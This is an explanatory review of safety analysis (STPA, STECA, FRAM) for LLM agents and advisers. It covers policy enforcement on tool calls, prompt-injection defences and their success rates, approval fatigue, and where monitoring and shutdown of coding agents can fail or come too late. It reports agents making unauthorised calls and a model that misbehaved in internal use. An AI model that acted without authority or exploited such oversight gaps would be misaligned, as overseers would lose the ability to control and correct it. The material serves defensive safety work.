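Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, provide some evidence of how common such errors are. They ran five small and medium-sized Qwen models as customer-service agents in simulated retail, airline and telecom settings. A program checked every call against a formal version of the company's policy, and stopped 1,702 calls. Some calls broke more than one kind of rule:

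- 572 lacked authority. In 338 of these the agent tried to change something without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it acted on something that did not belong to the customer.
- 551 were invalid. Nearly all of these were telecom agents calling tools that belonged to the customer's own device.
- 411 came too early, mostly before the agent had identified the customer or read the relevant record.
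- 313 were calls that the policy prohibits in any case, such as certain flight cancellations.

The program also stopped calls that did not fit the current state of the records, such as cancelling a flight that has already left.

These counts overstate the danger because they include repeated attempts and calls that could not have worked. Without the check, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that went through and changed something, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The counts are more useful as a reason for the analyst to look closely at the arguments of each call, especially whose record it affects and whether that person agreed. They don't measure missing follow-up calls, because the program can only stop calls that an agent makes.

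### Enforcement outside the model in 2026

Several groups have built the kind of check that Doshi and colleagues only planned. In Sankar and colleagues, the program blocked every forbidden call. Agents completed 72.7% of their tasks without any check. They completed 70.9% when the refusal message named the rule a call had broken, a difference that could be due to chance, and 68.9% when it reported only that the call had not run, a statistically significant drop. The refusal message is feedback to the agent, so an analyst should include it in the diagram and consider what the agent will do next.

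Their program also treats a customer's confirmation more strictly than the calendar agent treats its user's. Each confirmation covers one exact action, including its details, and works only once. Under such a rule, the user's agreement to move the meeting could not have authorised the contents of the email. The program also uses its own records, not the model's claims, to determine whether the customer has agreed. *NOMOS* (2026) similarly accepts facts only from real tool results and what the user has said, not from the model's own claims.

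In a second test, on prompt injection, the check reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents in this test had read-only permission, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom setting, where tasks rarely required changes, success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The overall figures therefore partly reflect how little the agents were allowed to do.

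Some attacks do harm through the agent's written reply, without a tool call. In the customer-service and travel settings, these attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time with the check and 41.0% without it. A list of the model's commands to its tools would not include the reply, because it goes to a person, who may act on it.

A mustlist is harder to enforce than a blocklist because there is no call to intercept. *Kairos* (2026) can refuse an action, release it or defer it to a second decision procedure, but none of these produces an action that the agent has left out. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) can express the rule that one call must eventually follow another. That rule counts as broken only if the session ends without the second call, and by then the meeting has been moved without anyone being told. The calendar rule is stricter because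 the emails must come *directly* after the change. Software could therefore refuse every other call until the agent has sent them, though the agent might still stop working without sending them.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. In its example, a security team requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. If some path through the plan leaves a ticket open, the checker returns that path and the model revises the plan. However, the checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

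*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that separates commands from feedback by using two language models. One turns the user's request into a plan and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools. An injected instruction therefore cannot reach the model that issues commands. It can still change a value, such as an address, so CaMeL records where each value came from and checks that record before a tool uses the value.

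This restores the distinction between commands and feedback, but it also blocks some legitimate tasks. Girrens and Wang also have a model write the full plan before it sees any results, and they reject plans in which untrusted data would influence a sensitive action. In one standard test, no attacks of the type they tried succeeded. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53% to 29% when they turned on the data rules, mainly because many ordinary tasks, such as paying an invoice, require an agent to act on outside information.

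Checking software applies a bad rule as reliably as a good one. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception can still produce a wrong decision. Sankar and colleagues proved that their program applies its rules correctly, but the proof does not cover mistakes in the rules themselves, which a language model drafted and people corrected by hand. The analysis should therefore list unsafe control actions for the checking software too, such as allowing an email that contains private details or refusing a notice that attendees need.

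### Does this work only for narrow agents?

Rules for three calendar tools are much easier to write than rules for an agent that can browse the web, write programs and use any tool it finds. Doshi and colleagues largely accept this objection, which is why they chose a narrow example. They argue that narrow agents are still useful for work such as rescheduling meetings. They would give up some autonomy and usefulness for stronger guarantees, and they think some high-stakes settings should have no agents at all.

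The later work suggests that "narrow" can include much more than a calendar. Sankar and colleagues covered 43 tools in their three customer-service settings with 45 rules. Xiao and colleagues keep their rules separate from the model, so that different agents doing the same kind of task can share them. Both approaches still depend on knowing what each tool does. Of the calls that Sankar and colleagues' program blocked in the prompt-injection test, 13% used tools whose effects it could not determine, such as general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Blocking such tools makes sense for a customer-service agent, but a coding agent may need them for most of its work.

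## Drawing the model as an adviser to a person who acts

Many language models have no tools that can change anything. They answer questions, and the people who read the answers decide what to do. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, examined such a system for military planners. It would save time by answering questions about planning orders, which can each run to more than 100 pages.

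In an adviser diagram, commands run from the person down to the process, and the model's answers run up to the person as feedback. Suppose a planner asks whether a road is open on Tuesday, and the model wrongly answers that it is. The planner then schedules a supply convoy on the closed road for that day. This is the planner's unsafe control action. The model's answer appears only in the fourth step of STPA, as one possible cause of that action, because it gave the planner a false process model.

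### Where the model's errors appear

Thomas's four classes of scenario show how the convoy could end up on the closed road:

| Class of scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision on correct feedback | The model answers that the road is open. The passage quoted below the answer shows that it is closed, but the planner goes by the answer |
| Wrong feedback | The model answers that the road is open and quotes no source |
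| Command not carried out as given | The planner schedules the convoy for Wednesday, but the scheduling software records Tuesday |
| Process not responding as it should | The convoy receives the right date and leaves a day early |

The model makes the same mistake in the first two rows, but the planner had the quoted passage, which showed the true situation, in only one of them. The remedies therefore differ. A planner who overlooked the passage may need a clearer screen or more time, whereas a planner who never had it needs a system that shows its sources. In both cases the analyst still has to find out why the model was wrong.

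A planner can also make a bad decision after good advice. If the model has been wrong several times that week, the planner may ignore a correct warning that the road is closed.

The planner's question to the model is also a command, and it can be unsafe, for example if the planner pastes secret text into a system that outsiders can read. An adviser diagram therefore needs two sets of commands from the same person, one for queries to the model and one for actions in the world.

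There is little published guidance on this role. Barrett and colleagues list a human controller with AI assistance as a separate type of control loop, but leave it out of their detailed analysis. Their table of AI-related causes covers an AI inside the controlled process, so an analyst needs to adapt it before using it for an adviser.

### Seventeen unsafe control actions, one of them human

Schulker did not draw the system purely as an adviser. It has three main parts. An embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, a retrieval agent uses those numbers to find relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from the passages. Schulker treats the outputs of all three as control actions and lists 17 unsafe ones:

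- Three belong to the embedding model, such as representing the question incorrectly.
- Four belong to the retrieval agent, such as missing relevant records.
- Four belong to the language model: it gives a non-factual response, a late one or none, or reveals information it should not share.
- Five belong to the system as a whole or its outside interface, such as giving access to unauthorised people.
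- One belongs to the human, who fails to oversee the outputs.

His example treats a planning decision based on faulty information as the loss. No entry in the list covers the planner's own commands, so the list would be the same whether the planner uses the answer to find the right page or copies it straight into an order.

A list organised by component did suit Schulker's purpose of helping developers choose among the many available measures of language models. He linked each unsafe control action to losses and to types of measure, and found that some types were irrelevant to those losses. He also found nothing in the research literature of the time that helped to measure the risks to cyber and information security.

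### Six scenarios between query and harm

Charnetzki and Pomales, who work with the non-profit research organisation MITRE, cite Schulker's talk and analyse the same type of system, but they start their analysis with the person. They describe a chain from query to output, decision and harm, with safeguards possible at several points. Access controls and training come before the query. Checks on the output and information about sources help the user detect a bad answer, and the user can then override it or switch to another method.

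The example uses business intelligence so that it can stay unclassified. An expert asks the system about competitors' activities to help recommend a response to a supervisor. The expert is also an adviser, so an analyst extending the example would have to decide whether the supervisor's decision belongs inside the boundary.

Charnetzki and Pomales kept the list to six scenarios because long lists overwhelm the managers and users who help set priorities for testing. For each one they supply questions about the planned use, two ratings and suitable tests:

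| Scenario | Questions to ask | Technical risk | Mission impact | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user generates malicious content | Is the system public? Does it hold sensitive information? Which other systems can it reach? | High | Moderate | Simulated attacks, benchmarks, the model's documentation |
| A user engages in unauthorised use | Are some tasks reserved for people or especially consequential? Could the data support other tasks of that kind? | Low | Moderate | Simulated attacks |
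| A harmless prompt produces unacceptable content | Are the topics sensitive? Could they trigger biases? Could the data reveal information about the system? | Low | Low | Simulated attacks, benchmarks, the model's documentation |
| Poor output goes undetected | Do queries need complex reasoning? Do the data contradict themselves or public sources? Do they answer queries directly or only by inference? How will users judge quality? | High | High | User tests, accuracy and relevance of answers, quality of retrieved passages, benchmarks |
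| The user cannot correct poor output | How can users respond to it? What fallbacks exist, and how do users start them? | Low | High | User tests |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Does the workflow require human review and approval? Could users lose their skills? What might stop them adopting the system? | Moderate | Moderate | User tests |

Experts in AI rate the technical risk, and users or experts in the mission rate the impact. The ratings are for the fictional example, and the slides don't explain them, so they should not be applied to a real system. Still, it makes sense that undetected poor output is the only scenario rated high on both. An adviser's mistake does harm when a person acts on it, and people are more likely to act on a mistake they have not noticed.

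Charnetzki and Pomales match two scenarios, reliance and the inability to correct output, with user tests alone. An analyst can't learn about either from a model's published scores, and a tester without access to real users would have no evidence on them.

The six scenarios fall into different STPA categories. Unauthorised use is an unsafe command to the model, while undetected poor output and over-reliance are causes of unsafe decisions. None of the six specifies a particular decision, so an analyst who starts from this list still has to write down what the user might do, such as recommending a price cut to match one that a competitor never made.

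### A drafting tool drawn as a controller

Tetteh and colleagues draw their drafting tool's model as a controller, although it advises an engineer, who makes the judgement. They also draw a validator that checks the draft, a voting layer that compares drafts from several models, an export gate that can hold back a report, and the engineer on call. The control actions include generating hazards, flagging errors, overriding the gate and distributing the report.

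Asking how each of these could be unsafe led to dangers that mostly concern how people and software handle the analysis. Tetteh and colleagues turned them into eight governance principles:

| Danger | Principle |
|---|---|
| A call to the model leaves no record | Log every call |
| Nobody can reproduce a run because its settings are missing | Save the settings and inputs of every run |
| The model version changes unnoticed between runs | Record the exact model and version |
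| Logs keep sensitive text for longer than necessary | Store digital fingerprints of the text by default |
| The principles in the model's prompt change between runs | Record which set of principles applied |
| The voting layer treats differently worded versions of one finding as separate | Match findings by meaning |
| Someone emails a report with unresolved errors | Hold back PDFs and emails until the checks pass |
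| A tampered system description steers the analysis | Treat outside text as data and never as instructions |

The tool's code enforces these principles. An engineer can override the export gate, but only by giving a written reason, which the tool records.

If the model had been drawn as an adviser, the top entry on the list would instead have been that the engineer approves an analysis that omits a critical hazard. None of the eight principles prevents this. The automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, missing types of unsafe control action and unverified standards, and a draft can pass them all and still omit a critical hazard. Under a separate set of 21 principles, though, the model should ask the engineer what is missing and invite challenges. However, an analyst who concentrated on the engineer's decision could easily overlook an unlogged call or a change of model version.

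In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to analyse language models that support safety engineers. They identified risks in both the tool's behaviour and the engineers' interaction with it, and they recommend validation practices and training for the engineers.

Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether models could recover the eight principles by running STPA on a description of the tool. A strong pair, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered all eight between them, while a weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recovered three. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models' ability, not the wording of the principles, limits how many they recover.

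The test does not support that conclusion well. Both pairs had the eight principles in their prompts, and most of the principles include an instruction to list the matching unsafe control action, so the strong pair's score may partly reflect how well it follows instructions. The weaker pair found six of the eight when its prompt contained no principles. Over three runs, it averaged 4.7 without them and 3.0 with the full set.

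Tetteh and colleagues also cite near-zero scores on physical systems, such as automatic brakes, as evidence that the principles are specific to AI tools. However, the weaker pair produced the zero scores in their comparison across systems, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone averaged 3.7 out of 8 on a medical infusion pump. The dangers don't depend on this test, because an engineer can check directly whether a tool logs its calls or lets a faulty report through.

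### Over-reliance is a cause

Analysts disagree about where over-reliance belongs in the analysis. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) analyses an AI that helps doctors diagnose disease from images. The AI is not a language model, although the prototype uses one to summarise the reasons for a diagnosis. The paper draws the doctor and the AI as controllers side by side and identifies 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. Because both are controllers, the analysis covers a misleading diagnosis from the AI as well as a doctor's failure to verify it.

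Their first hazard is that the doctor relies too heavily on the system, which in STPA terms is a cause rather than a hazard. This matters because analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, and the resulting constraint, that the doctor must not rely too heavily on the system, seems hard to test. An unsafe control action would be more useful, such as "the doctor confirms a melanoma without examining the image when the mole is harmless". Designers can then look for ways to make the doctor examine the image, and analysts can list over-reliance as one reason the doctor might not.

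### How approval becomes automatic

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the fluency and persuasiveness of language models may make this bias worse.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes how this could happen to a safety engineer who starts from an AI draft. The draft determines which kinds of hazard seem relevant. Checking the draft takes time the engineer could have spent looking for what it omits. An engineer who finds something new may doubt it because the model did not list it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

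Siddique multiplies these effects together. Suppose that an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the model finds 65%. The engineer then reviews the model's draft, and Siddique assumes that the four effects leave 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of the engineer's ability to find what the model missed:

0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.85 ≈ 0.09

The engineer finds only about 9% of the missing hazards, and the final analysis contains 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09 ≈ 68% of the total. That is worse than the engineer's 85% without any help. For the review to do as well as the engineer alone, the model would have to find about 84% of the hazards itself. (The paper gives 74%, which does not follow from its formula.)

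If the engineer instead works first and then asks the model for gaps, Siddique's result is 90%. But this leaves out the time pressure he included in the other calculation. With the same pressure, his formula gives about 67%, which is no better than reviewing a draft. The percentages, which Siddique acknowledges are not measurements, illustrate how several modest effects can add up to a large one. They also suggest that working first helps only if the engineer gets enough time.

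Anthropic has published data on a simpler kind of approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to require users' approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

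Most of the commands are probably safe, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and that figure alone does not prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The software vendor Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's results from August 2026, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

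Anthropic used this comparison to justify a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable, but the gap is very large. Anthropic has since made automatic mode the default on several plans. For users who keep that setting, the agent has changed from an adviser to a controller for the commands that once needed approval, and the classifier has become a controller too.

When a person approves every recommendation, the adviser diagram is still correct, but in practice the model's recommendations determine what happens. The analyst can account for this by repeating the third step and treating each recommendation as a command. For the planner, this would add entries such as "the model recommends Tuesday when the road is closed on Tuesday". STPA's worst-case assumption supports the extra work, because the person may fail to catch the mistake.

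### Feedback that would reveal it

An adviser diagram usually has feedback arrows to the person who approves. It also needs a feedback arrow from the approval step to whoever is responsible for the workflow, such as a supervisor or the system's operator. Otherwise approval may become automatic without anyone noticing, because the records of a careful reviewer and a careless one can look alike.

Planted errors provide the clearest evidence. The supervisor adds recommendations known to be wrong, in a setting where approving them does no harm, and counts how many of them people catch. The supervisor should break this count down by how long each person has been working, because a single average would not show the decline from 17% to 5%.

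Where planted errors are impractical, the supervisor can compare the rejection rate with the model's known error rate. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. If an engineer accepts 97% of the drafts from a model with that record, the approvals are weak evidence that the drafts are correct. The supervisor can also have people record their own answer before they see the model's, then check how often they switch and whether they were right to.

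Rejection rates can also show which approvals people take seriously. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they seem to read it. This is a reason to ask users for fewer, larger decisions, or to refer only the riskiest calls to them, as the confirmation tier does for the calendar agent.

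Warnings about individual cases need the same scrutiny. Hagiwara and colleagues propose alerting the doctor when two methods of explaining a diagnosis highlight different parts of the image. They treat an agreement score of 0.4 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as low. In their example, the AI confidently labels a mole as melanoma, but the score is 0.363, so a warning prompts the doctor to look again. However, the average score across their 40 test images was 0.13, with little variation, so nearly every image would trigger the warning. They have not yet tested the design with doctors, who might well learn to ignore the warning.

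## Drawing the model as a process that people govern

When a person approves a request, they control one step of a model's work. People also give broader commands when they set the model a task, change what it may access, replace it with another version, or stop it. An analyst who draws these commands puts the model in the position of the governed process, where the wheel brakes are in the Autobrake diagram. The controllers above it are users, developers and safety staff, and the analyst looks for unsafe control actions among their commands.

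For a coding agent inside a company, the commands might look like this:

| Command | Who gives it | What they need to know | How it could be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Engineer | Whether the agent is still doing the task as specified | The engineer corrects the agent only after it has finished the task wrongly |
| Change permissions | Administrator | What the agent can access and what the task requires | The administrator leaves the agent with access to a live database after the task that needed it |
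| Replace the version | Developer | How the new version behaves with the same prompts and tools | The developer installs a version that nobody has tested with those tools |
| Stop | Engineer or safety staff | What the agent is doing now | Safety staff stop the agent after its faulty code is already in use |

The third column lists feedback, much of which someone will have to build. An agent may report that it has finished a task, but that report comes from the controlled process itself and could be wrong, so the engineer also needs another source, such as test results or a log of tool calls.

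Instructions also fail differently from the other three commands, because they are text that the model interprets. An instruction can arrive intact and still have no effect. In Thomas's scheme, this counts as a process not responding as it should. The other three act on the software around the model and are more likely to go wrong in delivery, for instance by reaching the wrong copy of the agent.

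OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case of people governing a model. During limited internal use, a model trained to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited access.

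In an STPA diagram, pausing and restoring access are commands from the company to the model. The monitor is a new controller with its own command, so analysts need to list its unsafe control actions, such as failing to pause a harmful session. The user's decision to continue is another new command, which is unsafe if the alarm was real.

### An analysis in which only people give commands

Barrett and colleagues recognise that a model can have two roles at once, but they analyse only its role as a governed process in detail. In their diagram, people control a system that is already in operation and contains an AI.

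Their example is an agent that reads the chats of terrorism suspects for an intelligence agency. If the agent detects that someone is planning a bombing, it alerts an intelligence officer. Other people oversee the system by checking samples of the chats, both flagged and unflagged, and comparing the agent's alerts with information from other sources. They can update the agent, change which terms trigger an alert, or require extra screening before anyone acts on one.

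The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat. All four unsafe control actions belong to the overseers:

- They do not withdraw or modify an agent that performs badly.
- They update an agent that needs no update, which may cause new errors.
- They withdraw or modify a bad agent too late.
- They withdraw the agent, wrongly conclude that it is safe, and put it back into use.

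The last entry is a case of stopping too soon. This type of error rarely applies to tool calls, but it applies more often to the commands people use to govern a model, because many of these have a duration. For example, a suspension can end too early, or a temporary permission can last too long.

None of the four entries covers the agent's failure to raise an alert. In this diagram, that failure is behaviour of the process, so it appears only in the loss scenarios. The officer who receives the alerts is also part of the process, so no entry covers an officer who ignores a correct alert. False alarms also get little attention. The overseers are supposed to keep them within limits, but the people affected by false alarms appear only in the table of scenarios, not in the list of losses.

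This focus is reasonable for an analyst who has to improve how people supervise a model. To find out how the agency could miss a bombing, the analyst would also need to examine the officer's decisions, treating the agent's alerts as feedback.

The example is most useful for explaining why people might govern a model badly. The overseers may miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples, or depend on the agent so much that they keep using it despite its errors. Their process model may also be outdated, leading them to underestimate the agent and rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system, or to overestimate it and give it work it cannot do. Barrett and colleagues add that people may relax a new safeguard after a period without accidents, even though that may have been luck.

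### The data scientists behind the trail assistant

The trail assistant of Hong and colleagues runs inside ChatGPT. It answers requests, such as one for dog-friendly trails, by querying a trail database through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. This makes the assistant a controller of those queries, but the worked example covers only the data scientists' changes to the model and its prompts.

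The researchers used GPT-4o to help them think of 10 to 15 possible controllers or other design changes for each of their 50 merged hazards. They then pursued only three hazards: poor personalisation, no central place to monitor the system, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They did not pursue the hazard of the assistant recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or dangerous conditions, although it is the only one of their printed examples that could directly injure a hiker.

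The paper gives two unsafe control actions, both about timing. One is a careless upgrade, which could happen because the data scientists trust the new version's improvements and do not check how it works with the API. The other is a change made too late, which could happen because they have too much data and too few tools to see what needs attention first.

These entries are too general to test. A more useful one might be "the data scientists replace the model before confirming that the new version still checks the database to see whether a trail is open". An analyst who drew the assistant as a controller could also write "the assistant recommends a trail without checking whether it is open". The second entry matters even if nobody changes the model, because the original version could also skip the check.

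The worked example improved the monitoring. Hong and colleagues had planned a dashboard of the system's performance, but they found that nothing ensured the operator would look at it regularly, notice problems, or keep paying attention after many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for tracking and eliminating false alarms, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. An analyst who looked only at the model's answers would have had little reason to propose these changes.

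Hong and colleagues say that an analysis this broad quickly became unmanageable without technical support. They could use a language model to generate hazards for all the losses in a few minutes for under two dollars, but people still had to decide which hazards mattered.

### A coding agent with both roles

A model that people govern often controls something itself. The most complete published example is the coding agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Carlucci and colleagues draw three controllers, which have seven commands between them:

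- The safety and security team can stop a running copy of the agent, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model.
- Software engineers can stop a copy, instruct it through chat, or change its permissions.
- The agent writes code and runs shell commands, both of which act on the company's codebase.

The agent is thus a controlled process for the people above it and a controller of the codebase below it. Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions, of which 11 belong to engineers, five to the safety team and six to the agent. The table below shows how many actions lead to each hazard. Most actions lead to more than one hazard, so the columns add up to more than 22.

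| Hazard | Actions by people | Actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task requires | 9 | 2 |
| AI output enters use without effective independent checks | 9 | 4 |
| Only automated filters decide what monitoring data people see | 3 | 0 |
| Safeguards do not match the agent's abilities or autonomy | 14 | 4 |
| The agent has a task beyond what anyone has validated it for | 7 | 4 |
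| The agent works faster than people can detect problems and intervene | 0 | 2 |
| The agent influences its own evaluation, monitoring or training data | 0 | 1 |
| Technical dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or return to an earlier state | 4 | 2 |

People account for 16 of the 22 unsafe control actions, largely because they give five of the seven commands. Each command produced about three unsafe control actions, whoever gave it. The ratio therefore reflects the control structure the analysts drew and is not evidence that people are the greater danger.

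The table shows why the analyst should draw both roles. If the analyst left out the agent's own commands, no unsafe control action would lead to the hazards about the agent's speed and its influence on its own evaluation. The same would be true of the hazard about filtered monitoring data if the analyst left out the people's commands.

Some of the links are doubtful, though. All seven of the people's actions under "a task beyond what anyone has validated it for" are unnecessary or premature interventions, such as stopping an agent that is working normally. It is hard to see how such interventions would leave the agent with too difficult a task. The more obvious harm is lost work, but Carlucci and colleagues, unlike Mylius, do not list lost productivity as a loss. By the rule in the *STPA Handbook*, a hazard is probably missing from their list.

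The list also leaves out an important command, which is to approve or reject a code change. Carlucci and colleagues assume that a person normally reviews the agent's code before it enters the shared codebase, and one of their hazards is that this review does not work. They kept the diagram simple on purpose, and a separate part of their paper lists fifteen controllers, including a human code reviewer. An analyst who added the reviewer to the STPA diagram could write entries such as "the reviewer approves a change that contains a security flaw".

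### From 250 scenarios to 35

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 scenarios across Thomas's four classes. The scenarios were too detailed for such a simple diagram, so the team had a separate copy of the model group them into general types. Their text reports about 30 types, but their table lists 35: ten in which the controller makes a wrong decision on correct feedback, nine in which the feedback is wrong, seven in which the command is not carried out as given, and nine in which the process does not respond as it should.

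The types mostly concern people. Of the 35, 34 explain at least one unsafe control action by people, and only 13 explain one by the agent. Some describe familiar problems in organisations:

- A controller knows the safe action but would pay a personal or organisational price for it.
- A controller assumes that someone else is dealing with the problem.
- A controller has seen so many harmless warnings that a real one no longer causes concern.

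The agent's own actions get less attention. Carlucci and colleagues link 11 types to the safety team's failure to stop a harmful copy of the agent, but only one, excessive trust based on past performance, to the agent writing harmful or insecure code. Another type, in which code that is safe by itself creates a vulnerability when combined with existing code, would be an obvious match, but the table links it to the agent *not* writing code when it should.

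The grouping step probably misplaced or lost some causes. Carlucci and colleagues describe the types as candidates, not a complete list. Anyone who reuses the list should work through the four classes again for each command, especially the agent's.

### When the command to stop comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues use one unsafe control action to illustrate the method: the safety team stops the agent, but only after it has produced harmful output. Four of their types of scenario explain how this could happen:

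- The team recognises the problem, but the company's decision procedure takes too long.
- The signal is delayed, queued or lost on its way to the team.
- The signal reaches the team but is buried in routine data.
- Other automated systems have already picked up the harmful output when the command arrives.

They also describe a command that another controller has to relay, which adds delay. They link this only to the team failing to stop the agent at all, but it could equally explain why the team stops it late.

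These delays add up. A stop is in time only if

time to detect + time to review + time to decide + time to carry out < time until the harm occurs.

Carlucci and colleagues cite a delay of about 30 minutes before human review in OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents, which they count from the end of the interaction. The starting point matters because agents can work alone for hours. If an agent made a harmful change ten minutes into an eight-hour session, and the monitor examined the session only when it ended, a person would see the change 8 hours and 20 minutes after it happened. By then the agent would have finished, so it would be too late to stop it.

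According to Barrett and colleagues, a controller who cannot react in time has to predict what the system will do, and predictions about a complex AI are likely to be poor. It may be more practical to slow the agent or speed up oversight. Carlucci and colleagues require the company to detect and intervene faster than the agent acts whenever safety is at stake. If the company cannot do this, it should slow the agent or hold back its output until oversight catches up.

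OpenAI's newer monitor takes the other approach and speeds up the oversight. It can pause a session before a person has looked at it, so the first response no longer has to wait for human review. OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the test covered only kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

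A faster monitor does not help if people are unwilling to act on its warnings. In a scenario from Mylius, the safeguards team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish important research. The causes are organisational and human: security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers, and decision-makers underestimate the damage. Another of his scenarios has technical causes, a software bug and no check that a command worked.

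Barrett and colleagues describe the same reluctance more generally. A company may depend on a model for revenue or essential services, and managers who have staked their reputation on it may resist evidence that they should shut it down. An analyst can look for this reluctance by asking what the person who can issue the stop command would lose by using it.

Other commands can come too late. In the chat-monitoring example, the overseers may decide to update the agent and then wait for testing and approval while the agent continues to miss threats. The analyst should estimate the delay for each command separately, because a company might be able to stop an agent in seconds but need weeks to correct it.

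### Commands that nobody is named to give

An analyst who draws a safety team at the top of the diagram assumes that someone has the authority to stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues examined such assumptions with a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), from Fleming's 2015 MIT thesis. Analysts apply STECA to a description of how a system is meant to operate, before they have the details of its design or without them.

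AI companies do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic company from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. For each command, they recorded who gives it, what it acts on and what feedback comes back. Where the documents did not specify one of these, the team marked it as absent. They then compared the results with other evidence, such as research and whistleblower accounts, to see which requirements companies meet in practice.

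The result was a table of 21 control relationships and about 50 points about whether they are complete and consistent. The documents describe monitoring and code review in some detail, but name nobody to carry out four commands:

- Maintain the policy on what the model may access.
- Assess catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, and produce quarterly summaries.
- Pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model if confidence in it falls.
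- Report safety incidents to the regulator.

Carlucci and colleagues find that an outsider cannot check whether anyone does these jobs. California law requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so companies may well have assigned the jobs to someone without saying so publicly.

In the STPA diagram, the safety team can stop a copy of the agent or replace its output, but the public documents do not identify who can pause or reroute the model's use as a whole. This gap also affects the STPA results. Carlucci and colleagues ran STPA and STECA in parallel, but recommend that future analysts run STECA first so that the STPA team knows which controllers it is only assuming. An analyst inside a company can ask who would currently give the pause command and whether that person would need anyone else's permission.

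The documents also leave out who writes the rules for several safeguards, namely access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and the restricted environments in which agents run. If nobody is responsible for these rules, they can become steadily more permissive while each safeguard still works as designed. Code review might not reveal this, because reviewers look at one change at a time.

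A third finding is less convincing. Carlucci and colleagues say the documents name someone who can expand a model's use, by authorising temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Yet their table gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap may concern only who can withdraw a model that is already in use.

### How safeguards drift

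Safeguards can also weaken without anyone giving an obviously unsafe command. To study this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. A FRAM analyst describes a system as a set of activities and asks how normal variation in several of them could combine to cause harm.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities: developing software with the agent, generating code, adding it to the codebase, monitoring the agent, providing computing resources, and setting policies. They found four ways in which control could weaken although no single part has failed:

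- The policies loosen together. Staff add exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have caught nothing, and leave review requirements unchanged while the agent produces more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once.
- The company installs a new model while the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The codebase fills with the agent's work, including tests and documentation. People then judge new code partly by standards that the agent wrote, so its systematic errors become harder to notice.
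- The reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and checks whether the code fits the explanation when an independent judgement is needed. This can affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

A new model causes a sudden mismatch, but looser policies and agent-written standards can develop over months. The monitoring may not compensate, because its result can arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code.

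STPA can find some of this too. One of the 35 types of scenario is a controller who gradually stops responding to warnings. FRAM also shows that shared policies can weaken several safeguards. The STPA diagram made this hard to see, since none of its seven commands sets a monitoring threshold or a review requirement. If the diagram included a policy owner as a fourth controller, the analyst could write "the policy owner leaves an exception in place after the task that required it" or "the policy owner does not update the monitoring before the company installs a new model". FRAM may therefore have helped partly by revealing a controller missing from the diagram.

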